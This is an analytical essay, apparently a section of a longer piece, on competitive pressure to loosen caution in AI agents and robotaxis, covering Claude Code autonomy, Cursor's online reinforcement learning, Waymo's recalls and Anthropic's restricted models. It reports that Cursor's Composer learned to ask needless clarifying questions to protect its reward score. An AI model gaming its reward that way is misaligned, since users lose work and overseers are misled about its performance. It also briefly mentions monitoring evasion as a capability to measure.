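In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared limits on the capability of superintelligence relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), had already suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely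 options.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed shared measures but pointed out that perplexity describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it to write code, solve problems and behave well. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capability. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3.

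Kaplan's other objections are that developers can shift a model's measured perplexity by changing how they train or test it, and that limiting perplexity would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

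A developer can train a bold policy and a cautious one from the same pretrained model, and the two will then have exactly the same pretraining perplexity. Even an outsider who verified the figure perfectly couldn't tell from it which policy customers were using. Publishing the figure also gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, as Pachocki acknowledges, and that kind of information increased the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

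Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Tests of the finished model would at least reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. However, if a bolder policy scored higher, a capability index would show that the model had improved but not that its developer had made it less cautious.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026, comes closer to what the split would need. According to Gan, each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so Gan concludes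 that each lab gains as much as before from moving faster and that the accord will not slow the race.

An external auditor with enough access could verify the split. The auditor could compare a digital fingerprint of the released file with that of the approved one, read the caution setting from the company's systems, and run the policy on unpublished tests to see how often it picks poorly understood actions. Outsiders without that access could test only the product's behaviour. Those tests would rarely reveal a tail loss, and the behaviour could change the next day. The accord does not require auditors to make these checks, and companies need not publish the results, so a rival might never learn of a breach.

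The frequency of audits also matters, because a developer can change a caution setting between them. In the example where firms choose every month, a firm gains by switching if the switch stays hidden for seven months. An annual audit would leave enough time for that, but a quarterly audit would expose the switch sooner, as long as the rival heard the result promptly.

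## How agent autonomy changes the choice, and who makes it

An audit can show which policy a developer has released, but not how customers run it. Many customers now give AI agents long tasks, such as rewriting a program, and can often choose the agent's autonomy, or how much it does without a person approving its steps. Autonomy can increase the work lost to caution, because an agent that stops to ask may get nothing done until someone answers. Customers can also remove some of the agent's caution themselves. Some agents keep learning after release, so the released policy has to explore.

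### Questions that wait until morning

Suppose a cautious agent stops to ask a person a question on a random 2% of its steps. A bold agent never asks, but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm at each step. Both start a task in the evening, and nobody will answer questions until morning.

| Steps in the task | Chance that the cautious agent finishes without asking | Average share of the steps it completes overnight | Chance that the bold agent causes harm |
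|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 36% | 62% | 0.5% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 24% | 2% |

The chance of finishing an n-step task without asking is 0.98ⁿ, and the chance of harm is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. The cautious agent could finish 82% of the 200-step tasks only if it asked on no more than about one step in 1,000.

Longer tasks increase both what an agent loses by asking and the risk of harm. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step for a task finished by morning and nothing for an unfinished one, and the cautious agent causes no harm. The bold agent then does better on average if the harm subtracts less than about 1,830 points on 10-step tasks, or less than about 9,920 on 200-step tasks. The threshold rises only slowly for tasks longer than that.

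If someone is available to answer the agent's questions, the length of the task no longer affects whether caution or boldness is better. When each question takes h of a person's time and the agent then carries on, the cautious agent loses an average of 0.02h per step. The bold agent loses an average of one ten-thousandth of the harm per step. These losses are equal when the harm is equivalent to 200h, whether the task has 10 steps or 200. In this example, long tasks favour boldness only when nobody is available to answer.

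The table also assumes that every step carries the same chance of a question or an accident, whatever happened before. Questions probably cluster in unclear tasks. If half of all tasks raised no questions and the agent asked on 4% of the steps in the other half, the average would still be 2%, but about half of the 200-step tasks would finish without a question. Clustering reduces the risk of harm much less. If half the tasks carried no risk and the rest carried a 2 in 10,000 chance of harm per step, the chance of harm over 200 steps would still be about 2%. The table may therefore greatly overstate the share of long tasks interrupted by questions while getting the risk of harm roughly right.

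Researchers disagree about how failures accumulate in real agents. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) studied tests by METR, a research organisation that measures a task's length by how long a human needs for it. He found that a constant chance of failure per minute fitted the results well. Under that model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes one day's work half the time completes two days' work a quarter of the time. The tasks it completes 99% of the time are only about a seventieth as long as those it completes half the time.

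Ord now concludes, contrary to his earlier view, that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes this conclusion but shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot establish it. Suppose half of all tasks never fail and the other half have a 50% chance of failing each hour. In the first hour 25% of the tasks fail, and in the second hour 17% of the remaining ones do. The rate falls because many of the harder tasks have already failed, even though no task has become safer.

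Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these explanations. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found evidence against a declining rate for five leading models in one release. In another release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The analysis also relies on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that an agent's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. A manual review of failures in three agent tests found signs of a similar pattern in roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures, although deciding which steps were wrong is partly a matter of judgement. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats the independence of errors as a useful starting assumption rather than an established law. It concludes that long tasks tend either to go fine or to go badly off course,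 and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

Long tasks can also weaken caution when an agent has to condense its record of the work. *The Horizon Gap* warns that a method designed to keep information relevant to the task may drop safety instructions given at the start, because they may not come up again until the agent breaks one. A developer could therefore release a cautious policy that becomes less cautious during the tasks that nobody is watching.

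### Tools and agents

Some proposals for safe AI would have a person take every action. The AI would be a tool that only gives information or advice, as a route planner does, whereas an agent acts on its own conclusions. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that agents will outcompete tools for two reasons.

One reason to remove human checks is that people are slow. If a person accounts for a fraction f of the time a job takes, speeding up everything else can make the job at most 1/f times as fast. Gwern's example is a trading system in which a human overseer accounts for half the delay, so no improvement in the software can more than double its speed. The person's share of the total time also grows as the software gets faster. If an agent works for 90 minutes and a person checks for 10, removing the check saves 10% of the time. Once the agent needs only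 10 minutes, removing the check saves half.

Gwern's other reason is that acting helps a system learn. An experimenter who chooses each test based on earlier results can often learn more from the same number of tests than one who fixes them all in advance. Gwern adds that an agent can always act as a tool by only giving advice, so the best agent should never be worse than the best tool. This assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, which is doubtful when the danger is a rare but severe loss.

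The argument about learning does little to weaken the case for the split, since the explorer already acts to learn. It would favour releasing the explorer only if the AI had to keep learning after release. The argument about speed applies more directly, because it concerns the deployed product. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to persist.

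Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic about the market in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agree with part of Gwern's case. They expect that if a person has to approve every decision, either that person will become a rubber stamp or a less safe product will win. But they think few real tasks require superhuman speed, and they expect businesses to reject poorly controlled AI because it will make too many mistakes.

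Supervision does not have to mean approving every action. A company can audit a system before using it, monitor it and call a person when something looks wrong, limit its permissions, or make its actions reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own model, Claude, to classify a sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a person who approved only the irreversible actions in a 200-step task would get about 1.6 requests on average instead of 200. The agent would still have to stop at least once in about 80% of such tasks, if irreversible actions were spread at random. Some actions that are reversible in principle may also be hard to undo.

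Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation about businesses is most convincing for frequent errors, because many customers will never see a rare one. They recognise the general problem, and describe how companies in industries such as mining and meatpacking competed by neglecting safety, because others bore the costs and customers could not easily judge the danger. In their account, these races ended when regulation made the companies bear the costs. Their optimism therefore depends partly on regulators, and their argument does not show that competition alone would preserve a cautious policy.

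### Users who switch off the questions

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. At the time of Anthropic's study, published in February 2026, it asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

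Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns (the stretches of work between starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users. Many experienced users seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something went wrong. This works only if the user is watching and can step in before the damage is done. The longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, though the median turn lasted only about 45 seconds.

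The longest turns grew in length smoothly, without jumping when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models were not the only cause, and suggests that users also came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious work. If so, an agent's autonomy can grow even when its developer does not change its policy.

In August 2026 Anthropic announced a more autonomous default for many Claude Code users, in which an automated check reviews actions instead of the user approving each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of permission requests. Most requests were probably harmless, but Anthropic suspects that many people were approving them by reflex. Users looked harder at larger decisions, and rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

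A quarter of interactive sessions also started with the permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point either bypassed them or told the agent to stop asking permission for certain kinds of commands. The released product was therefore more cautious by default than in use. A developer could keep the split and still have customers who make the cautious policy much bolder.

Greater autonomy also seemed to increase output. Among business customers that adopted the new mode, its users completed about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for inclusion in a project. The comparison was not randomised, so people who chose more autonomy may already have been more productive, and more code is not necessarily better code. Still, such a figure gives customers a reason to want fewer interruptions, whether or not the developer has rivals.

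The same report contains evidence that removing the permission requests made the product safer. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replaced one ordinary permission request with a request to run a plainly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the automated review caught 89%. The testers also became less careful during a session, catching about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

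Human and automated review together would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands in this test, only six commands more than automated review alone. More autonomy could still increase the total danger by leading agents to attempt more dangerous commands. But people missed 86.4% of them and automated review missed 11%, so an agent under automated review would have to attempt nearly eight times as many before more got through than under human review.

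Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. The sessions were not a random sample, and users may choose different modes for different work.

All these figures come from the company that sells the product and wanted to change its default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Even so, moderately more care would not close a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

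These results weaken a simple version of the argument against the split. A policy that asks constantly may be slow and still not very safe, so replacing it with a more autonomous one does not necessarily trade safety for performance. But the results compare two ways of supervising an agent, so they do not show that a bold policy is safe without checks. The automated review is itself a form of caution, and customers may be more willing to leave it on.

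Several parties decide how much autonomy an agent has. Anthropic chooses the default and the available settings, individual users can change their own mode, and a company's administrators can set a default for their staff. A programmer who bypasses the checks on a personal project bears much of the risk, while an employee who does so on a company's systems may get credit for finishing early while the company or its customers bear any loss. If the company expects to pay for accidents, its administrators can choose a more cautious default than Anthropic's.

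### What agent developers say about limits

Companies that build products on AI models also choose how cautious those products are. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers of agent products, all at IBM. The developers often reduced risk by making their products less like agents. Fifteen of them restricted how freely an agent could adapt, for instance by fixing some of its actions or responses in advance. Eight limited its tools or environment, seven added human approval or otherwise reduced its autonomy, and five gave it easier goals.

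Twelve developers described a trade-off between reducing risk and improving performance. One said of an agent's tools that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Ten said that work on risks competed with business priorities, nine mentioned time pressure and 22 mentioned engineering costs. These answers support the claim that caution often requires giving something up, and that developers notice. But the pressures they describe are mostly internal, such as schedules and limited staff, and could loosen a policy even in a company without competitors.

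Commercial motives also made the developers more cautious. Fourteen prioritized risks that could make the agent do its task badly, 13 prioritized risks that could deter users, and 11 prioritized risks that could bring legal or regulatory trouble. One had replaced an adaptable agent with a predefined workflow to make the system more predictable. Another said that if their agent's performance fell below 80%, it would actively harm the customer's system.

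The developers paid less attention to harms further from the product. They rarely raised job losses or end users' privacy as central concerns, and 15 said they had limited control over, or responsibility for, risks from other teams' components. This fits the argument's second premise, since the developers responded most to harms that would hurt the product. Lee and colleagues caution that their sample includes only people at one company who had already worked on reducing risks, so developers elsewhere may be less careful.

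### Products that learn from their users

The split assumes that exploration happens before release. This assumption is easy to meet if the released policy stays fixed, but some products keep learning from their users, and an agent cannot learn from actions it never tries.

Even a cautious policy explores a little within a task. The warehouse robot might look into the loading bay to see whether it is blocked before choosing its route for that trip. To explore across tasks, the robot would drive through the bay on one trip, perhaps at a loss, to find out whether to use it on later ones. In the split, the explorer makes those experimental trips, but a robot that improves through use has to make them while working for a customer.

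If a policy explores by making random moves, the developer can turn them off. But a network may instead learn when exploring is worthwhile. In that case, no separate component produces the exploration, so the developer cannot remove it without further training.

A company might hope to avoid learning in use by collecting one very large set of data before release. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, studied how many rounds of data collection an algorithm needs. In each round it can deploy a policy, or a random mixture of policies, and record many runs, but it can change its approach only between rounds. They proved that for some environments the number of rounds must grow at least in proportion to

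H / ⌈log_d(N × H)⌉

where H is the number of steps in the task, N is the number of runs per round, d is the number of features that describe each situation and action, and the brackets mean rounding up. With d = 10, a million runs per round and a task of 100 steps, the formula gives 12.5. With 200 steps it gives about 22. The proof leaves out a constant factor, so these are not exact numbers of rounds, but they show how the requirement grows with the length of the task.

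An agent may be unable to see the later steps of a task until it does the early ones well. Huang and colleagues give the example of a treatment with several stages. If the first stage does not help, patients may leave, and the doctors collect too little data on the second. A larger first trial does not fully solve the problem, because most of its patients may never reach the later stages.

With a good simulator, the explorer can complete all these rounds before anyone releases a policy, so the theorem does not undermine the split between the two policies. Where simulators are poor, as in medicine, some rounds may have to involve real people. In that case, the company can still keep the policies separate by limiting the explorer to supervised trials, but it can't confine the explorer to simulation.

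Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that learns from live users. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept or ignore the suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day and that Cursor trained it on which suggestions people accepted. The training method lets the policy act partly at random, then makes high-reward actions more likely and low-reward ones less likely.

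This method needs data from the current version of the policy, so Cursor had to release each new version to users before it could calculate the next improvement. Releasing a version and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours. The same policy served customers and gathered data, whereas the split would give these jobs to separate policies.

Learning from users made Tab more restrained. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and rejected fewer.

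The reward explains why. In a simplified version that Jackson and colleagues give, the model earns 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one and gets 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. If an accepted suggestion earned 0.9 and a rejected one lost 0.1, the threshold would fall to 10% and the same training would produce a bolder model. The reward here determines how cautious the model is, although the policy explores throughout.

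According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised Copilot, its rival programming assistant, for the highest possible acceptance rate. It later realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, and added other measures, such as how much of the accepted text stayed in the programmer's code.

Cursor later used live training for Composer, an agent that edits code, and the agent became more cautious. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. Without a correction, the agent would have edited far less. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

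This is a documented case of a developer making a policy bolder because its caution interfered with the product. Cursor had a good reason, since many of the agent's questions protected its score rather than helping the user. But a company that wanted to outdo a rival by making its agent ask fewer questions could change the reward in the same way and give the same explanation.

The mistakes in these examples do fairly little harm. A programmer sees a Tab suggestion before accepting it, and Cursor tests each new version of Composer for serious declines before releasing it. But the feedback on Composer usually arrives within an hour, so an edit that pleases the user today and opens a security hole next year would earn a good reward, and live training could reinforce whatever led to it.

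A company could restore part of the boundary by letting a learning version serve a small group of informed users and giving everyone else a fixed version that has passed its tests. For a product as large as Tab, 1% of traffic would still provide about four million requests a day. Most users would get improvements later, which is a disadvantage when a rival updates its product every few hours.

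## Robotaxis, where a cautious driving policy was made more assertive

Cursor made its programming agent bolder because too much caution interfered with its work. Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, similarly made its driverless taxis more assertive in city traffic. This case is a more serious test of reducing caution, because a driving mistake can kill someone and regulators and researchers count the failures.

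### From deferential to "confidently assertive"

For years Waymo's cars were extremely polite. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reports that they let the other driver go first when both reached a stop sign at the same time. Such politeness delayed passengers. One frequent rider in San Francisco told Bindley that her car once waited several minutes behind a double-parked vehicle while people unloaded furniture. Until recently, she would not take a Waymo downtown. The politeness also affected other traffic. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said that cars become disruptive when they are too passive.

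By June 2025, people had noticed a change. SFist, a San Francisco news site, described cars that began rolling forward at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. Later that year, people saw a pair of Waymos change lanes together in a tunnel, and another set off from a four-way stop without waiting its turn. In September, police in San Bruno pulled one over for an illegal U-turn, but California law did not yet let them ticket a car without a driver. Some people reported cars rolling through stop signs, although Waymo says it designs them to stop fully. The frequent rider now takes Waymos downtown and thinks they manoeuvre at least as well as an Uber driver.

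A handful of sightings cannot show how often the cars behave this way, but Waymo has confirmed the general change. Ludwick told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was "really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco", especially because the city gets so busy.

### Commercial reasons and safety reasons

Ludwick's reason is largely commercial, since a taxi service cannot grow in a busy city if its cars get stuck. SFist reported that David Margines, another Waymo product director, said the company wanted passengers to arrive sooner. He also said that an assertive driver is more predictable because it does what other people on the road expect. According to Margines, the company's data showed that the changes had made the cars safer, but SFist had not seen the data.

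The safety reason is plausible, because a car that hesitates where a human would go may be hit from behind. Waymo's published crash figures are consistent with this. Through June 2026, its cars were in 88 front-to-rear crashes that injured someone, 48% fewer than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance. The reduction was 96% for crashes between vehicles at intersections. Front-to-rear crashes made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, but the published totals do not show how often the Waymo was in front.

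A single manoeuvre can both reduce risk and save the passenger time. Ludwick's example is a delivery truck that blocks a lane beside a double yellow line. The law forbids crossing the line, but it also forbids obstructing traffic, and Waymo's cars now go around the truck as a human would. Suppose that crossing the line is four times as risky as waiting behind the truck for a minute. A car designed only for safety should cross if the expected wait is longer than four minutes. If the company values saving a minute of the passenger's time as much as avoiding the risk of a minute's wait, each minute counts twice as much, and the car should cross if the expected wait is longer than two minutes. Someone who saw a car cross could not tell which calculation it had used.

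### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. In September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for one and then drove around it, close to students getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October. In its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

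In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles and explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour. The software then sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It had already installed corrected software on every affected car between 5 and 17 November.

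The violations continued, and the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car stopped and asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car was cautious enough to ask, but asking did not prevent the violation because the worker's answer was wrong, much as asking for approval did not help when testers approved dangerous commands from Claude Code.

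On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the December fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. The regulator said that most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo reported finishing the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta six. In one of the Austin violations, a car stopped briefly and then moved while a student was crossing. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

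### Closed lanes and police signals

Waymo also had trouble on faster roads. In May 2026, it filed a recall because its cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). It paused freeway rides the same month after cars drove into construction zones. According to a separate recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Waymo resumed freeway service later in the year.

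The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes. Three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. Another car had tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway.

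California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, where the DMV has no authority. Before it lifts the restriction, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

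On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from that fault and was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of the month. The other concerns intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions but something then briefly obstructed the officer. Waymo finished updating the software for that fault on 6 November.

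### Did assertiveness cause the failures?

None of these recall filings, investigations and news reports links the failures to the more assertive driving style. There is some reason to suspect a link with the school-bus fault, because it appeared in the same months as the change in style and both involve a car moving to avoid being in the way. But the feature behind that fault was older than the August release, and it was meant to make way for buses rather than to save passengers time. Waymo does not mention assertiveness in its explanation. The construction-zone fault may even have come partly from caution, if cars entered closed lanes because the software gave too much weight to avoiding something else.

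Growth is another possible explanation. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) attributes the problems to the fleet meeting situations it wasn't prepared for as it spreads to more cities. Waymo's mileage has also grown, from about two million miles a week according to NHTSA in October 2025 to more than four million in a later Waymo report. If the cars failed equally often per mile, that alone would double the number of incidents. New situations or added mileage could produce the failures that continued after a fix without any change in how boldly the cars drive, though neither excuses them.

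### Crash rates

Waymo's own study compares human drivers with its cars, using the 271.3 million miles the cars drove without a person at the wheel up to June 2026. The rates below are crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
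| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Waymo counts its crashes from the reports that companies must send to NHTSA. The human rates come from police records in the same cities, adjusted for the areas where Waymo drives most. For injury crashes, Waymo raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The human rates exclude freeways, so the comparison does not measure how safely the cars drive there.

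The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation independent of Waymo, also found a large safety advantage in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers removed duplicate reports and minor scrapes that a human driver would not normally report to the police. This left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. In San Francisco, the rate was only 35% lower. The data run from 2021 to 2024, before the cars began driving more assertively.

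Waymo's figures cover the period after the change. Its cars had driven about 100 million miles by July 2025, so more than 60% of the distance in the study came later. At about 170 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes, 83% fewer airbag crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If the human rates stayed the same, airbag crashes over the next 100 million miles must have been about 80% below the human rate, nearly as good as before. A large increase in crashes would have shown up in these totals, but a small one might not have, because Waymo was also improving other parts of the software and moving into new cities.

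Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. A car that passes a stopped school bus will usually hit no one, so it doesn't add to the total even if it put a child at serious risk. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists and disruption to emergency services. The recalls are therefore compatible with the good crash record, since Waymo's cars can be much safer than human drivers on average and still make particular mistakes that few attentive people would make.

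### How closely the case resembles the split

Ludwick describes regular updates to the software, and no source shows that Waymo trained both a bold policy and a cautious one and then chose between them. The case is therefore evidence that a company will gradually make a cautious policy more assertive, but not that it will replace it with a bold exploring one.

Some of the loosening may have come from learning rather than competition, as with the warehouse robot and its shortcut, because Waymo collected a great deal of driving data before its cars became more assertive. Margines's claim that the new behaviour is safer fits this explanation, while Ludwick's remark about scaling suggests that commercial need also played a part. To tell how much each contributed, an outsider would need to know what evidence Waymo required before it approved each change, and whether it lowered that standard to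 grow.

Ludwick also did not mention pressure from other robotaxi companies. The competition in Bindley's account comes from human drivers, whose speed passengers already know. A robotaxi company with no robotaxi rivals would still lose customers to Uber if its cars waited behind every delivery truck. Waymo's change is therefore better evidence that caution has a commercial cost than that a race between developers removes caution.

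Waymo owns its cars, which makes such a change easier to reverse. It installed the first school-bus fix on all 3,067 of them in 12 days, and it withdrew the whole fleet from freeways within about a week of the DMV's order. Regulators could force the withdrawal before anyone was hurt in a closed lane because the cars' mistakes were easy to see. Bystanders filmed the car that tried to pass the police, and the bus in Austin had cameras on its stop arms to record passing vehicles.

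## Stronger models that companies keep from the public but use themselves

AI companies run their strongest models out of public view, unlike Waymo, whose cars make their mistakes on public roads. The companies have also sometimes withheld or restricted these models, even though customers would pay for them. This is the closest evidence against the argument's fourth premise, that no law, liability, agreement or customer preference outweighs the gain from a bolder policy.

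This evidence is indirect because a stronger model does not necessarily follow a bolder policy. Boldness is how readily a model acts when it does not know what will happen, and a model of any strength can either stop and ask or go ahead. A company that withholds a strong model shows that it will sometimes give up performance, but not that it would withhold an exploring policy from its customers.

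### One model under two names

Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable is open to everyone, with safeguards that pass some queries to a weaker model. Mythos lacks some of those safeguards, and at its launch in June only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use it. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reports that an earlier preview had gone to about 150 organisations since April. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for access to Mythos through a verification programme.

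As in the split, the company has a version that performs better but gives most customers the other one. It could easily switch, because removing the safeguards requires no new training. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Anthropic published the performance gap in September, when it put Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in the same benchmark table. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Its cybersecurity safeguards had interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

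Anthropic therefore had a higher-scoring version ready and knew how much the restrictions lowered the score on this test, but kept them in place for the general public. It still earns some of the revenue by selling the less restricted version to customers it has vetted.

The two versions are also equally bold when no safeguard intervenes, because the same network chooses the next action in both. The safeguards may even make some mistakes more likely by passing work to a weaker model. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's attack tests was against the weaker fallback model.

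### What Anthropic held back in November

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. According to his explanation, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

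Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier (most capable) models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough. Amodei said this had delayed some launches, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. As an experiment, the company also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

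In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei warned that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom on safety. But he thinks competition can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

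If Amodei is right, caution can help a developer compete for staff, a benefit missing from the argument against the split. His evidence is his own experience at a company that benefits from a reputation for caution. The effect also depends on recruits knowing about the practice, so it would do little to prevent a gradual loosening that outsiders cannot see.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post questioned the announcement, asking whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later training stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim made so publicly.

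Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the delay was announced. They had begun trading on 19 November, after a record offering that raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Nolan notes that rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend, so the delay may not explain the rise.

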